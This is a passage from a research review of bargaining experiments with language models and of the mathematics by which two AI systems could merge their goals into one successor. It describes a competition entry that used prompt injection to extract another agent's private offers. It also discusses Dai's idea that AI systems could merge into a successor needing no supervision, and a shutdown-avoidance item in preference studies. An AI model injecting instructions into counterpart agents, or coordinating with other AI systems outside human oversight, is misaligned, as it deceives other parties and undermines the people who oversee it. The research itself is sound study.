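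Evidence on assigned personality is similarly modest. *Assessing Social Alignment* cites research in which more agreeable and more open people were more likely to accept an unfair offer. It also cites a 2024 study by Bose and colleagues, which gave models personalities in two games, including the ultimatum game. Personality never had opposite effects on models and people in these games, but Bose and colleagues considered the models imperfect stand-ins for people. They tested each trait only fully on or fully off.

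### Steering the model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs, instead of changing the prompt. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared this with prompting in Llama 3.3 70B, which responded to offers of a share of 100 tokens. For one method, they recorded the model's activity as it accepted or refused offers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe identifies a direction in the model's activity, and increasing or decreasing activity along that direction during play pushes the model towards accepting or refusing.

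Fan and colleagues' second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features with readable labels. They amplified the altruism feature. For comparison, they tried prompts of increasing strength, from a one-line altruistic persona to six worked examples with reasoning, and varied how many of the examples showed the offer being accepted.

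| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Offer at which it starts to accept |
|---|---|
| None | above 30 tokens |
| Altruistic persona | 10 tokens |
| Six worked examples, from all accepting to all refusing | about 10 to 40 tokens |
| Probe, at different strengths | targets of 30 to 60 tokens |

The model would refuse an equal split at a threshold of 60. The probe became less effective near the ends of its range, and the worked examples covered just as wide a range, so a good prompt nearly matches direct steering in this game. Either method can move the model's threshold by about 30 points, roughly two thirds of the gap between the most and least demanding of Araujo and Uhlig's models.

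Prompting did much worse on another task, a choice between a sure 50 tokens and a coin flip for a larger prize. A persona described as "barely" risk-taking changed nothing, while a "slightly" risk-taking one gambled for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, even though the sure amount was larger. Worked examples hardly changed the model's choices. The probe placed the prize at which the model switched to gambling anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

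It is less clear that the probe in the ultimatum game controls fairness or altruism. Fan and colleagues labelled every accepted offer as high altruism and every refusal as low, but a purely selfish responder also accepts low offers, because a small amount is better than nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the internal direction for generosity raised the minimum the model would accept. It is safer to say that Fan and colleagues' probe controls acceptance. They tested only responders, so their results don't show whether the probe would change offers.

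### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of prompts, a competition held in February 2025. 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract, and each met every other agent in both roles.

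GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and on dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warm agents earned more for themselves, created more value and left a better impression. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned less on the multi-issue contracts, while dominant agents earned more on those contracts and took more in the price negotiations. Warm agents came out ahead overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which tended to end without a deal.

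MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents with different negotiating styles. One, "The Art of the Deal", was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. The other, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use whatever it learned to extract every bit of value. It did well at reaching deals and at claiming value.

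Warmth probably helped so much because many negotiations failed. Between 25 and 37 per cent ended without a deal, depending on the scenario, compared with about 1 per cent of Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations. A hypothetical warm agent that reaches a deal in 80 per cent of negotiations and takes 45 per cent of the surplus in each deal would average 36 per cent overall, while a dominant one that reaches a deal in 60 per cent and takes 55 per cent would average 33. If both reached a deal in 98 per cent of negotiations, the dominant agent would average 54 per cent and the warm one 44.

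Warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side will stay at the table anyway, according to Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, quoted in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In experiments on people, expressing anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives, which is consistent with this.

The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because entrants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose that researchers set the two qualities themselves, at many levels and in every combination. They warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 on a scale may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that effects may differ between models.

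The 157 people who competed in both rounds saw how their first agents had done, and on average their second prompts were less warm and more dominant. Vaccaro and colleagues think competitive pressure may explain this. If everyone makes the same change, more negotiations will fail, much as they do when both users send a tough agent.

### Advice on tactics

Some of the most effective instructions concerned negotiating method rather than style. One entry told its agent to write a hidden analysis before negotiating, covering its goals, the value of each item, the point at which to walk away and the other side's likely priorities. It earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value. Its counterparts also gave the experience of negotiating with it the second-highest rating of any entry.

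Another entry, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, which means sending an agent text that it mistakes for instructions from its operator. It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It then used the reply to push for better terms. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent on its counterparts' ratings.

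Vaccaro and colleagues picked out these entries after seeing the results and did not test them with the tactic removed. Zhu and colleagues tested scaffolding more cleanly in *PieArena* by running the same models with and without it. It helped models such as Claude Opus 4.5 far more than GPT-5. Scaffolding seems to make up for preparation that stronger models already do unprompted. Prompt injection takes the opponent's private information instead of improving the agent's own play.

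### The people who write the prompts

In the competition's table negotiation, agents' average takings ranged from $3.46 with the worst prompt to $61.29 with the best. Most entries were much closer together, with an average of $37 and a standard deviation of about $8.

The competition's set-up also gave prompts more influence than they would normally have. Every agent's instructions began by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues added this after pilot tests showed that it made agents follow the entrants' prompts more closely. A company that adds a few lines of advice to an ordinary prompt will probably see more of the model's own habits.

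Imas and colleagues (2025) studied a marketplace in which people wrote prompts for agents that bargained on their behalf. According to Qian and colleagues, the agents' deals varied more than deals that people negotiated directly, even though all the agents ran on the same model. Liang and Xu summarise the result as differences between people carrying over into the deals and growing. This could happen because a person can change course after a bad opening, while an agent keeps following the same prompt. Misread prompts would also widen the spread, regardless of their writers' bargaining skills.

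Imas and colleagues varied the people but used one model, while Liang and Xu compared models using the same main prompt. Neither study shows whether the prompt or the model matters more, because that would require testing many prompts on many models. For now, the evidence that a prompt can outweigh a model's default is strongest for changing whose money is at stake and for worked examples of accepting or refusing. It is weak for general instructions to be self-interested and for demographic labels, which often produce a detectable change but have not been shown to produce a large one.

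## Do these experiments show what a model wants or how it plays an assigned part?

In almost every experiment so far, the model's payoff was a number in the prompt. Where real money or goods changed hands, as in the Osaka laboratory and Anthropic's office market, they went to people. An equal split may therefore reflect a preference for equal outcomes, a guess about what the user would approve of, or an answer the model remembers from textbooks and published experiments.

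These explanations make different predictions. A preference for equality should persist when the wording changes. A guess about the user should change with the user's apparent interests, and a remembered answer should disappear when the model no longer recognises the game. GPT-4 behaved differently when the ultimatum game had one extra turn, which suggests that its answers depend partly on memory.

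### Equal splits that depend on the wording

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with public weights on a dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?* Player A offers player B a share of a pot, and if B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so A loses nothing by offering zero. One prompt made the model player A and the user player B. Another described two strangers and asked the model to act as player A, and a third asked it to advise player A. The table gives the offers implied by the researchers' regressions for answers without a written explanation.

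| Model | Advising player A | Playing against the user | Acting as player A against a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two Mistral models and Llama 4 Scout could find the answer that pays best, since they advised player A to offer almost nothing, but they gave away far more when they held the pot themselves. A tendency to please the user explains part of this difference, because a user asking for advice presumably wants money. It doesn't explain why the Mistral models offered a stranger much more than they offered the user.

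OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered about half in all three versions, which looks more like a stable preference. But Phi 4 justified one offer of 40 per cent by noting that people commonly accept 40 to 50 per cent, which is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant when a refusal leaves A with the whole pot. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it explained its tiny offer as a bet that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". Both models seem to have recognised the ultimatum game and answered as if they were playing it. As with the generous offers in the actual ultimatum game, though, a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it chose.

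Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can sell a position at a discount but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. Both Llama 4 models then offered no discount, and other models generally moved towards zero. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers think the disguise worked partly by steering them away from the academic literature. But a currency trader has no reason to give a bank money, so a fair-minded person would probably offer no discount either. The result is equally consistent with the models repeating a remembered answer in the original game and with their having a preference for fairness that applies to sharing but not to trading.

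Cook and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers and concluded that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. But the offers can't establish how strong that dislike is. Their version of the formula adds a random element to each choice, with a scale λ. As an offer falls below half, the logarithm of its probability drops at a rate of (2β − 1)/λ, and as it rises above half, at a rate of (1 + 2α)/λ, where α is envy and β is guilt, as before. The data determine only these two rates, but the formula has three unknowns, so different values can fit equally well. For example, the rates are 5 and 10 when β is 1, α is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, and also when β is 1.5, α is 1.5 and λ is 0.4. The offers can show only whether guilt exceeds one half, the threshold for sharing equally.

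The models' patience, which determines the split in Rubinstein's theory, was even harder to infer. In a simulated job search, a worker either accepts a wage permanently or collects unemployment benefit while waiting for a better offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no level of patience can justify.

### Dividing goods among other people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had models divide goods among others, with no share for themselves. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem, and compared the answers with those of people in a 2007 study.

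One problem had three people, three goods and 5 units of money. Giving each person the right good produces values of 45, 40 and 45, and adding the money to the second person's share makes all three values equal. Human participants proposed this division 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 8 per cent, Gemini 2 per cent and the other two models never. Another problem had no money and only one perfectly equal division, which human participants chose 33 per cent of the time and the four models chose once in 400 answers.

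On this evidence, the models have no general preference for equality. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions and asked models to pick the fairest, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems. Claude chose it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of the five, while Gemini and Llama almost never chose it.

Part of the gap between people and GPT-4o or Claude is a matter of skill. The models' explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to whoever values them highly, which often gives a large total but rarely an equal split. With $10, an equal split takes no searching. A model might therefore offer half of a sum of money out of habit, but show no concern for equal outcomes when they take work to find.

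When the model was itself one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up value to benefit the others, whereas people's answers hardly changed. The experiment can't show how these models would bargain, because nobody could refuse a division. It also covered only four models, all from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, covers a broader set of models and found that they preferred stricter fairness rules than people did but behaved more selfishly. A model's judgement of what is fair is therefore a poor guide to what it will ask for.

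### Predicting what people approve of

Assistant training is one possible source of the approved answers. Shapira and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. For each decision, they gave the models the game up to that point and recorded the probability the models assigned to each option, such as accepting or rejecting an offer.

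In the alternating-offers games, the assistant versions predicted people's first-round decisions better than the base models did in 61 of 93 comparisons. From the second round on, the base models did better in 82 of 86. By then people are reacting to how the other side has treated them, and Shapira and colleagues argue that assistant training teaches models to expect conduct that people endorse, which leaves out much of the bluffing and retaliation that people engage in. When the models were told to take a selfish player's point of view, the base models still predicted better in 100 of 106 comparisons in bargaining and price negotiation.

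The study supports the idea that an assistant's equal split reflects a view of good conduct, but "what people should do" can mean either the game-theoretic choice or the socially approved one. Shapira and colleagues used the first meaning in the one-shot games, where they measured the correlation between a model's predictions and the Nash equilibrium. It averaged 0.41 for the assistant versions and 0.28 for the base models. In an ultimatum game between self-interested players, the game-theoretic offer is a penny and the socially approved offer is half. A model could learn either one as the proper answer, which may be one reason the offers of assistant-trained models vary so widely.

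These are still forecasts, not the models' own play. The people also played against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have reacted differently than they would in a game with another person.

### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

Other researchers skip the games and ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They had 23 models choose between pairs of them, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and adjusted these until the probability of choosing x over y came as close as possible to

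Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have a spread of 1 and averages one point apart, the model should choose the better one 76 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that chose at random. Larger models were more consistent, and their utilities were more alike.

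The method requires an answer of A or B, so even an indifferent model must choose one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they preferred both equally or that it depended. When asked about their preferences in general terms, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examines a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that models seemed to value lives in some countries above others. Models ranked the countries when the rating scale had no neutral midpoint, and the paper concludes that such answers are largely a product of the question's format.

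Even when a model is not indifferent between options, the strength of its preference can depend on how they are presented. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), 12 models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were worse in every respect. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, changed how strongly they preferred one to another. All 12 were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained one open model to match risk attitudes they had picked in advance, so a model's stable preference may be one that a developer trained into it.

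A more serious objection is that a model may rank outcomes without acting on the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind language-model judges compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done with a plain instruction to try hard beat work from the same prompt without it 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it.

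This experiment tests effort, whereas a bargainer mostly chooses between accepting an offer and making another. A fitted utility might still predict those choices even if it doesn't improve an essay. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It fits preferences to models' answers to a set of direct questions, then uses them to predict the same models' play in strategic games about shared resources. Every model earned more for itself in every game than its fitted preferences predicted. This result casts doubt on forecasting a negotiation from a questionnaire, but it doesn't prove that the models are fundamentally selfish, because a model may treat collecting points as its job in a game that awards them.

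### Evidence of bargaining over a model's own goals

A better test would give the model a choice that affects what it has to do next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative and equally long. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The models largely agreed on which kinds of question they preferred, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. However, six of the 20 were strongly biased towards the option in a particular position.

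None of these studies had models bargain over such tasks, but an experiment could ask two models to divide 200 words to alphabetise. If they fail to agree, each has to sort 150, so a deal saves them 100 words in total, and an equal split leaves each with 100. In a second version, failure leaves one model with 200 words and the other with 100. If both dislike each extra word equally, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 150 and 50, because each then saves 50 words. A model that bargains to avoid work should accept something close to this, while one that splits things equally out of habit will still propose 100 each.

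The same game with points in place of words would serve as a control. If a model changes its split in response to a penalty in points but not to one in work, it is following the payoffs in the prompt. The researchers would also have to measure beforehand how much each model dislikes the task, allow "I don't care" as an answer, and make the model do the work it agreed to.

Mixing real consequences with points would spoil the test. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models moved between rooms that held letters on different subjects, and entering some rooms earned coins. In the most extreme cases, models went in and out of rooms to collect coins without reading any letters, so their movements did not show which letters they preferred.

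A model's dislike of tedious work may also depend on its persona. If the dislike disappears when the prompt gives the model another character, it belongs to the default assistant character, and a negotiator with a different prompt may not share it. The test would therefore have to be run under several personas. It would also have to be repeated for each new version, because some developers' models changed sharply in cooperativeness from one generation to the next.

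## What do the findings imply about weights when AI systems merge their goals?

Two AI systems with different goals could avoid bargaining over every later decision by building one successor that pursues both goals. They would then bargain once, over how much weight each goal gets. The mathematics of such a merger is fairly well understood, and it implies that equal weights need not produce an equal split.

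### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list, begins with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face a new one, because people inside the merged company don't always act in its interest.

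Dai argued that two AI systems could avoid that last cost by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing it all their information and property. The successor would pursue exactly the goals they had agreed on, so nobody would have to supervise it afterwards. Each original system would need to check the design only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than working out what code an existing system is running. He suggested that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one this way.

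The successor maximises

w · U1 + (1 − w) · U2

where U1 and U2 are the utility functions of system 1 and system 2, which give every outcome a number. The bargaining weight w lies between 0 and 1.

The case for a weighted sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the parties and the successor all maximise expected utility, and the successor likes one option at least as much as another whenever every party does. Then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' functions. Treutlein (2023) states a version of the theorem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which is about cooperation between agents that can never communicate but face the same problem of choosing a compromise.

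A graph can show why weights appear. Each achievable outcome is a point, with U1 on the horizontal axis and U2 on the vertical axis, and the Pareto frontier is the upper right edge of the plotted region. Because the successor can choose at random between options, this edge never dents inwards, so at each point on it a straight line touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights, so every efficient deal corresponds to some w.

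Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weight w. With w = 1, the successor ignores system 2 and still reaches the Pareto frontier. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a machine, so they still have to bargain over w.

Dai also considered systems that stay separate but each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal. Treutlein proves that they must all use the same weights, at least when the frontier is smooth and each system's actions add separately to everyone's utility. Suppose system 1 uses w = 0.5 and system 2 uses w = 0.6. At the margin, system 1 can swap one point of U1 for one point of U2, while system 2 gives up 1.5 points of U2 to add one point of U1, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. If system 1 now makes one more point of U1 and system 2 makes one fewer, total U1 stays the same and total U2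 rises by half a point, because system 1 gives up 1 point of U2 and system 2 adds 1.5.

### Systems without a utility function

Real AI systems may have no explicit utility function to add up. A neural network could behave as if it were maximising a goal that is spread through its parameters in a form nobody can write down. Critics raised this objection when Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*.

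Dai replied that the systems don't need a formula. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their preferences and have the successor maximise a weighted average of their outputs. If those parts couldn't be separated from the rest, he saw no reason why other systems, nearly as intelligent, couldn't have separable preferences. Those systems could merge, coordinate better, and outcompete the ones that couldn't merge.

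The second half of the reply is about what competition would produce in the long run, so it has little bearing on today's language models. These models' preferences look only partly suitable for adding together. Fitted utility functions predict most of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes, but not how hard the model works for the outcomes it ranks highest. The preprint *Incoherent Values?* concludes that models still have some way to go before their values are fully coherent. It describes cycles, for example, in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. No utility function can represent a cycle, because A+ would need a higher utility than itself. Anyone building a successor to maximise such a model's "utility" would first have to replace some of its preferences, and the choice of which ones to replace could matter as much as w.

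Dai's 2019 post adds a non-mathematical condition for merging. A system that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so the question of weights might never come up for such systems.

### Equal weights depend on the units

A utility function records a system's preferences among options and among gambles over them. Multiplying every value of U1 by ten leaves system 1's choices unchanged but changes how the merged system ranks outcomes. With w = 0.5, the merged system now maximises 0.5 · 10 · U1 + 0.5 · U2, which ranks outcomes exactly as a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91, would have done on the old scale. In general, multiplying U1 by k turns an equal weight into a weight of k/(k + 1).

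An agreement on "equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the two systems also agree on units. Bargainers dividing money don't have this problem, because both sides count it in the same unit. Treutlein makes the same point about fairness: splitting the gains equally makes sense only when there is a common currency that is worth the same to both parties. Nearly all the experiments on language models provide one, in dollars, points or tokens.

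Putting both functions on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by how much it varies across the possible outcomes, does not always solve the problem. In Treutlein's counterexample, system 1 chooses between options A and B, and system 2 between C and D.

| System 1 | System 2 | U1 | U2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | D | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| B | C | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | D | −4 | 2 | −2 |

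Without a merger, each system does what is best for itself, so the outcome is A and C, and both get 0. The two utilities vary by the same amount over the four outcomes, so rescaling them leaves the weights equal. The sum is then largest at B and C, but system 1 gets −1 there, less than it gets without a merger, so it would refuse to merge.

Treutlein's alternative is to choose the outcome first, using a bargaining solution, and to work out the weights from it. The Nash bargaining solution suits this purpose because it doesn't change when a party rescales its utility. The weights that go with it follow a simple rule wherever the frontier is smooth. The product of the two gains, g1 × g2, stops rising when a 1 per cent gain to one side costs the other 1 per cent. A weighted sum stops rising at the same point if each side's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain, which gives

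w = g2 / (g1 + g2)

Suppose two systems divide a dollar. System 1 gets a utility of 2√x from a share x, and system 2 gets √(1 − x) from the rest. The Nash solution splits the dollar in half. The gains are then 1.41 and 0.71, so system 1's weight, w, is one third. With equal weights, system 1 would get 80 cents.

### How weights translate into shares

Even when both sides use the same units, the share a weight buys depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose each side values money linearly, so that 60 cents is worth exactly twice as much as 30. The successor then maximises

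w · x + (1 − w) · (1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) · x

If w is above 0.5, the right-hand side increases with x, so system 1 gets the whole dollar. If w is below 0.5, system 2 gets it. At exactly 0.5, x cancels out and every split is equally good for the successor. Because the frontier is a straight line, no weight singles out a point in the middle of it.

When extra money matters less the more a side already has, the frontier curves and the weight does its job. With square-root utilities, the successor maximises w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x). It stops moving money when the last cent adds as much on one side as on the other, which happens when x/(1 − x) = w²/(1 − w)². System 1's share is therefore

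w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

A weight of 0.6 gives 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent. With logarithmic utilities, the same reasoning gives a share equal to the weight.

Critch's cake example has the opposite problem from the dollar example. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and their robot can only give it to one of them or cut it in half. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, halving the cake gives a weighted sum of 20 for any w. Giving it all to Alice gives 30w, which is larger only if w is above two thirds.

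| Weight on system 1 (or Alice) | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities | Logarithmic utilities | Critch's cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | undetermined | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 84% | 70% | 100% |

Alice could bargain her weight up from 0.4 to 0.6 without getting any more cake. With linear utilities, though, moving from 0.49 to 0.51 would get her the whole cake.

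One proposed solution to the problem of the straight frontier is to bargain over a lottery instead of a single weight. To divide the dollar 60–40, the two systems build a successor that draws its weight once, before acting. With 60 per cent probability it draws a weight above 0.5 and gives system 1 the dollar. Otherwise it draws one below 0.5 and gives system 2 the dollar. One side ends up with nothing, but because both value money linearly, system 1 likes the gamble exactly as much as a certain 60 cents, and system 2 as much as a certain 40 cents. If either side disliked gambles over money, the frontier would be curved and a single weight would be enough.

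The lottery also depends on enforcement. Two countries could roll a die instead of fighting a war, but the loser might start the war anyway. Merging systems can avoid this problem if the successor already holds all their resources when it makes the draw, because the loser then has nothing to fight with.

As an alternative, Critch suggests altering the two utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. The systems could then aim for a specific division with an ordinary weight, with a tiny loss of accuracy. He also lists a related problem: a weight may select a whole flat stretch of the frontier, and part of that stretch may leave one side below its disagreement payoff, so the merger agreement has to specify which part is acceptable.

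### Weights that change with the evidence

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on how likely things are. Critch shows that without this assumption, a fixed weight is inefficient. In his example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the tint will be green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, so each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this deal, compared with 20 from an even split. Every fixed weight leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

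Critch proves that every efficient policy multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed, and uses each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that side. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees red, which Alice gave a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Since 0.9 is above two thirds, the robot gives Alice the cake. If both sides have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, derived the result again and tested it in a simple agent.

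The weight two systems bargain over is therefore only a starting weight. If both start at 0.5, and system 1 repeatedly assigns a probability of 60 per cent to what then happens while system 2 assigns 50 per cent, system 1's weight grows to 0.86 after ten observations. Both would accept this in advance, since each expects its own beliefs to predict better.

Critch's result applies to parties who know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

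### What carries over from the bargaining experiments

No published experiment appears to have had language models choose the weights of a merged system. In the closest experiments, models negotiate shared terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents bargain over several resources by writing contracts, in anything from formal notation to ordinary language, and then carry them out. They do poorly when the parties' situations differ. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), agents assigned opposing values, such as keeping a plan as simple as possible and preparing for every contingency, negotiate one plan. Any plan they agree on favours some values over others, but the agents don't specify weights.

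Conclusions about mergers are therefore extrapolations from games about money and points. They also depend on whether results for payoffs assigned in a prompt carry over to goals that a system has of its own.

Two similar models asked to agree on the weight w would probably say 0.5, the symmetric choice and the middle of the scale. In Affonso's games between models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, so no model asked for much more than half on average. That makes 0.5 a reasonable guess at the number they would name. It is a poor guide to who would benefit, because the effect of a weight depends on the units of each utility function. If U1 used units half the size of U2's, a weight of 0.5 would give system 1 80 per cent of a dollar under square-root utilities. The models might well miss this. When Hosseini and Khanna asked four models for fair divisions of goods, the models seldom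 found the equal one if it took any searching.

Modest demands would do less harm in a merger than in the Nash demand game, where the players lose whatever neither of them claims. If two systems each ask for a weight of 0.36, they lose nothing as long as they scale the weights up, because only the ratio between the weights affects what the successor does. The symmetry argument for 0.5 does not apply to systems with very different resources, and the poor results in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* suggest that current models would struggle with such mergers.

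**Developers.** There is fairly strong evidence that models from different developers split a surplus differently, at least for the three developers that Liang and Xu compared. Besides removing the messages and the discounting, they varied the models' size and reasoning effort, the size of the surplus, and the seller's initial beliefs about demand. The ordering of the developers stayed broadly the same, with some exceptions. The weights in a merger could therefore depend on who trained the systems.

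The findings are a poor basis for predicting which developer's systems would come out ahead in a merger. Liang and Xu's main figures are buyers' shares, and a merger has no buyer or seller. Small changes in format can also shift the shares. When Liang and Xu had the agents exchange only numbers, GPT-5 mini's share as a buyer rose from 42 to 51 per cent. They regard the shares as specific to the versions they tested, which fits the large changes in cooperation that Affonso found between model generations. A large difference in shares can also correspond to a smaller difference in weights. Under square-root utilities, the 70 per cent that buyers averaged in Alibaba's self-play corresponds to a weight of 0.60, and OpenAI's 40 per cent to a weight of 0.45.

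**Patience.** For merging systems, the harm from delay would be something like the risk that talks collapse or a rival gets ahead. The theory covers this case because a discount factor can represent the chance that talks survive another round. The system with less to lose from delay should then get the larger weight. Liang and Xu's agents moved in that direction, but by much less than the equilibrium predicts, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

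A merging system would also have to convince the other side that it could tolerate delay. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when a party's patience is private. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal to win a higher weight, and it would have the same reason to exaggerate its patience. Whoever writes a system's instructions could also exaggerate on its behalf. A system might also fail to use a real advantage, since models in the few tests of better disagreement payoffs mostly ignored or misjudged them.

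The first weight that either system proposes might anchor the final one, as opening prices seem to do. Anthropic's office market suggests that the asking price matters more than the bargaining style. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they gave in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic controlled for those prices, the aggressive instructions made no significant difference.

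There is decent evidence for anchoring in price haggling but little for weights. A high asking price for a lamp looks normal because a lamp has no obvious price, but an opening proposal of 0.8 for a weight might look outrageous because 0.5 is the obvious value. Anchoring is more likely to affect the choice of units. A system that proposed the scale for both utility functions could offer equal weights and still come out well ahead.

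**Stronger agents.** A weaker system might accept a poor weight for its goals without noticing. In Anthropic's market, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus agents, although the two averages may cover different goods. The people with the weaker agent seemed unaware of any disadvantage. The stronger agent's advantage within one developer's models is among the better-supported findings, though it can be small. When Liang and Xu replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 mini as the buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell only from 38 to 35 per cent. The pattern does not hold across developers, as Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show.

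A bad weight is more serious than a bad price because it applies to everything the successor ever does, whereas a bad price loses a few dollars and the next deal can be better. Critch's rule could also widen the gap between the systems' weights. If the more capable system predicts events better, its weight grows over time even if the weights start equal and it has no skill at bargaining.

### Would habits survive in more capable systems?

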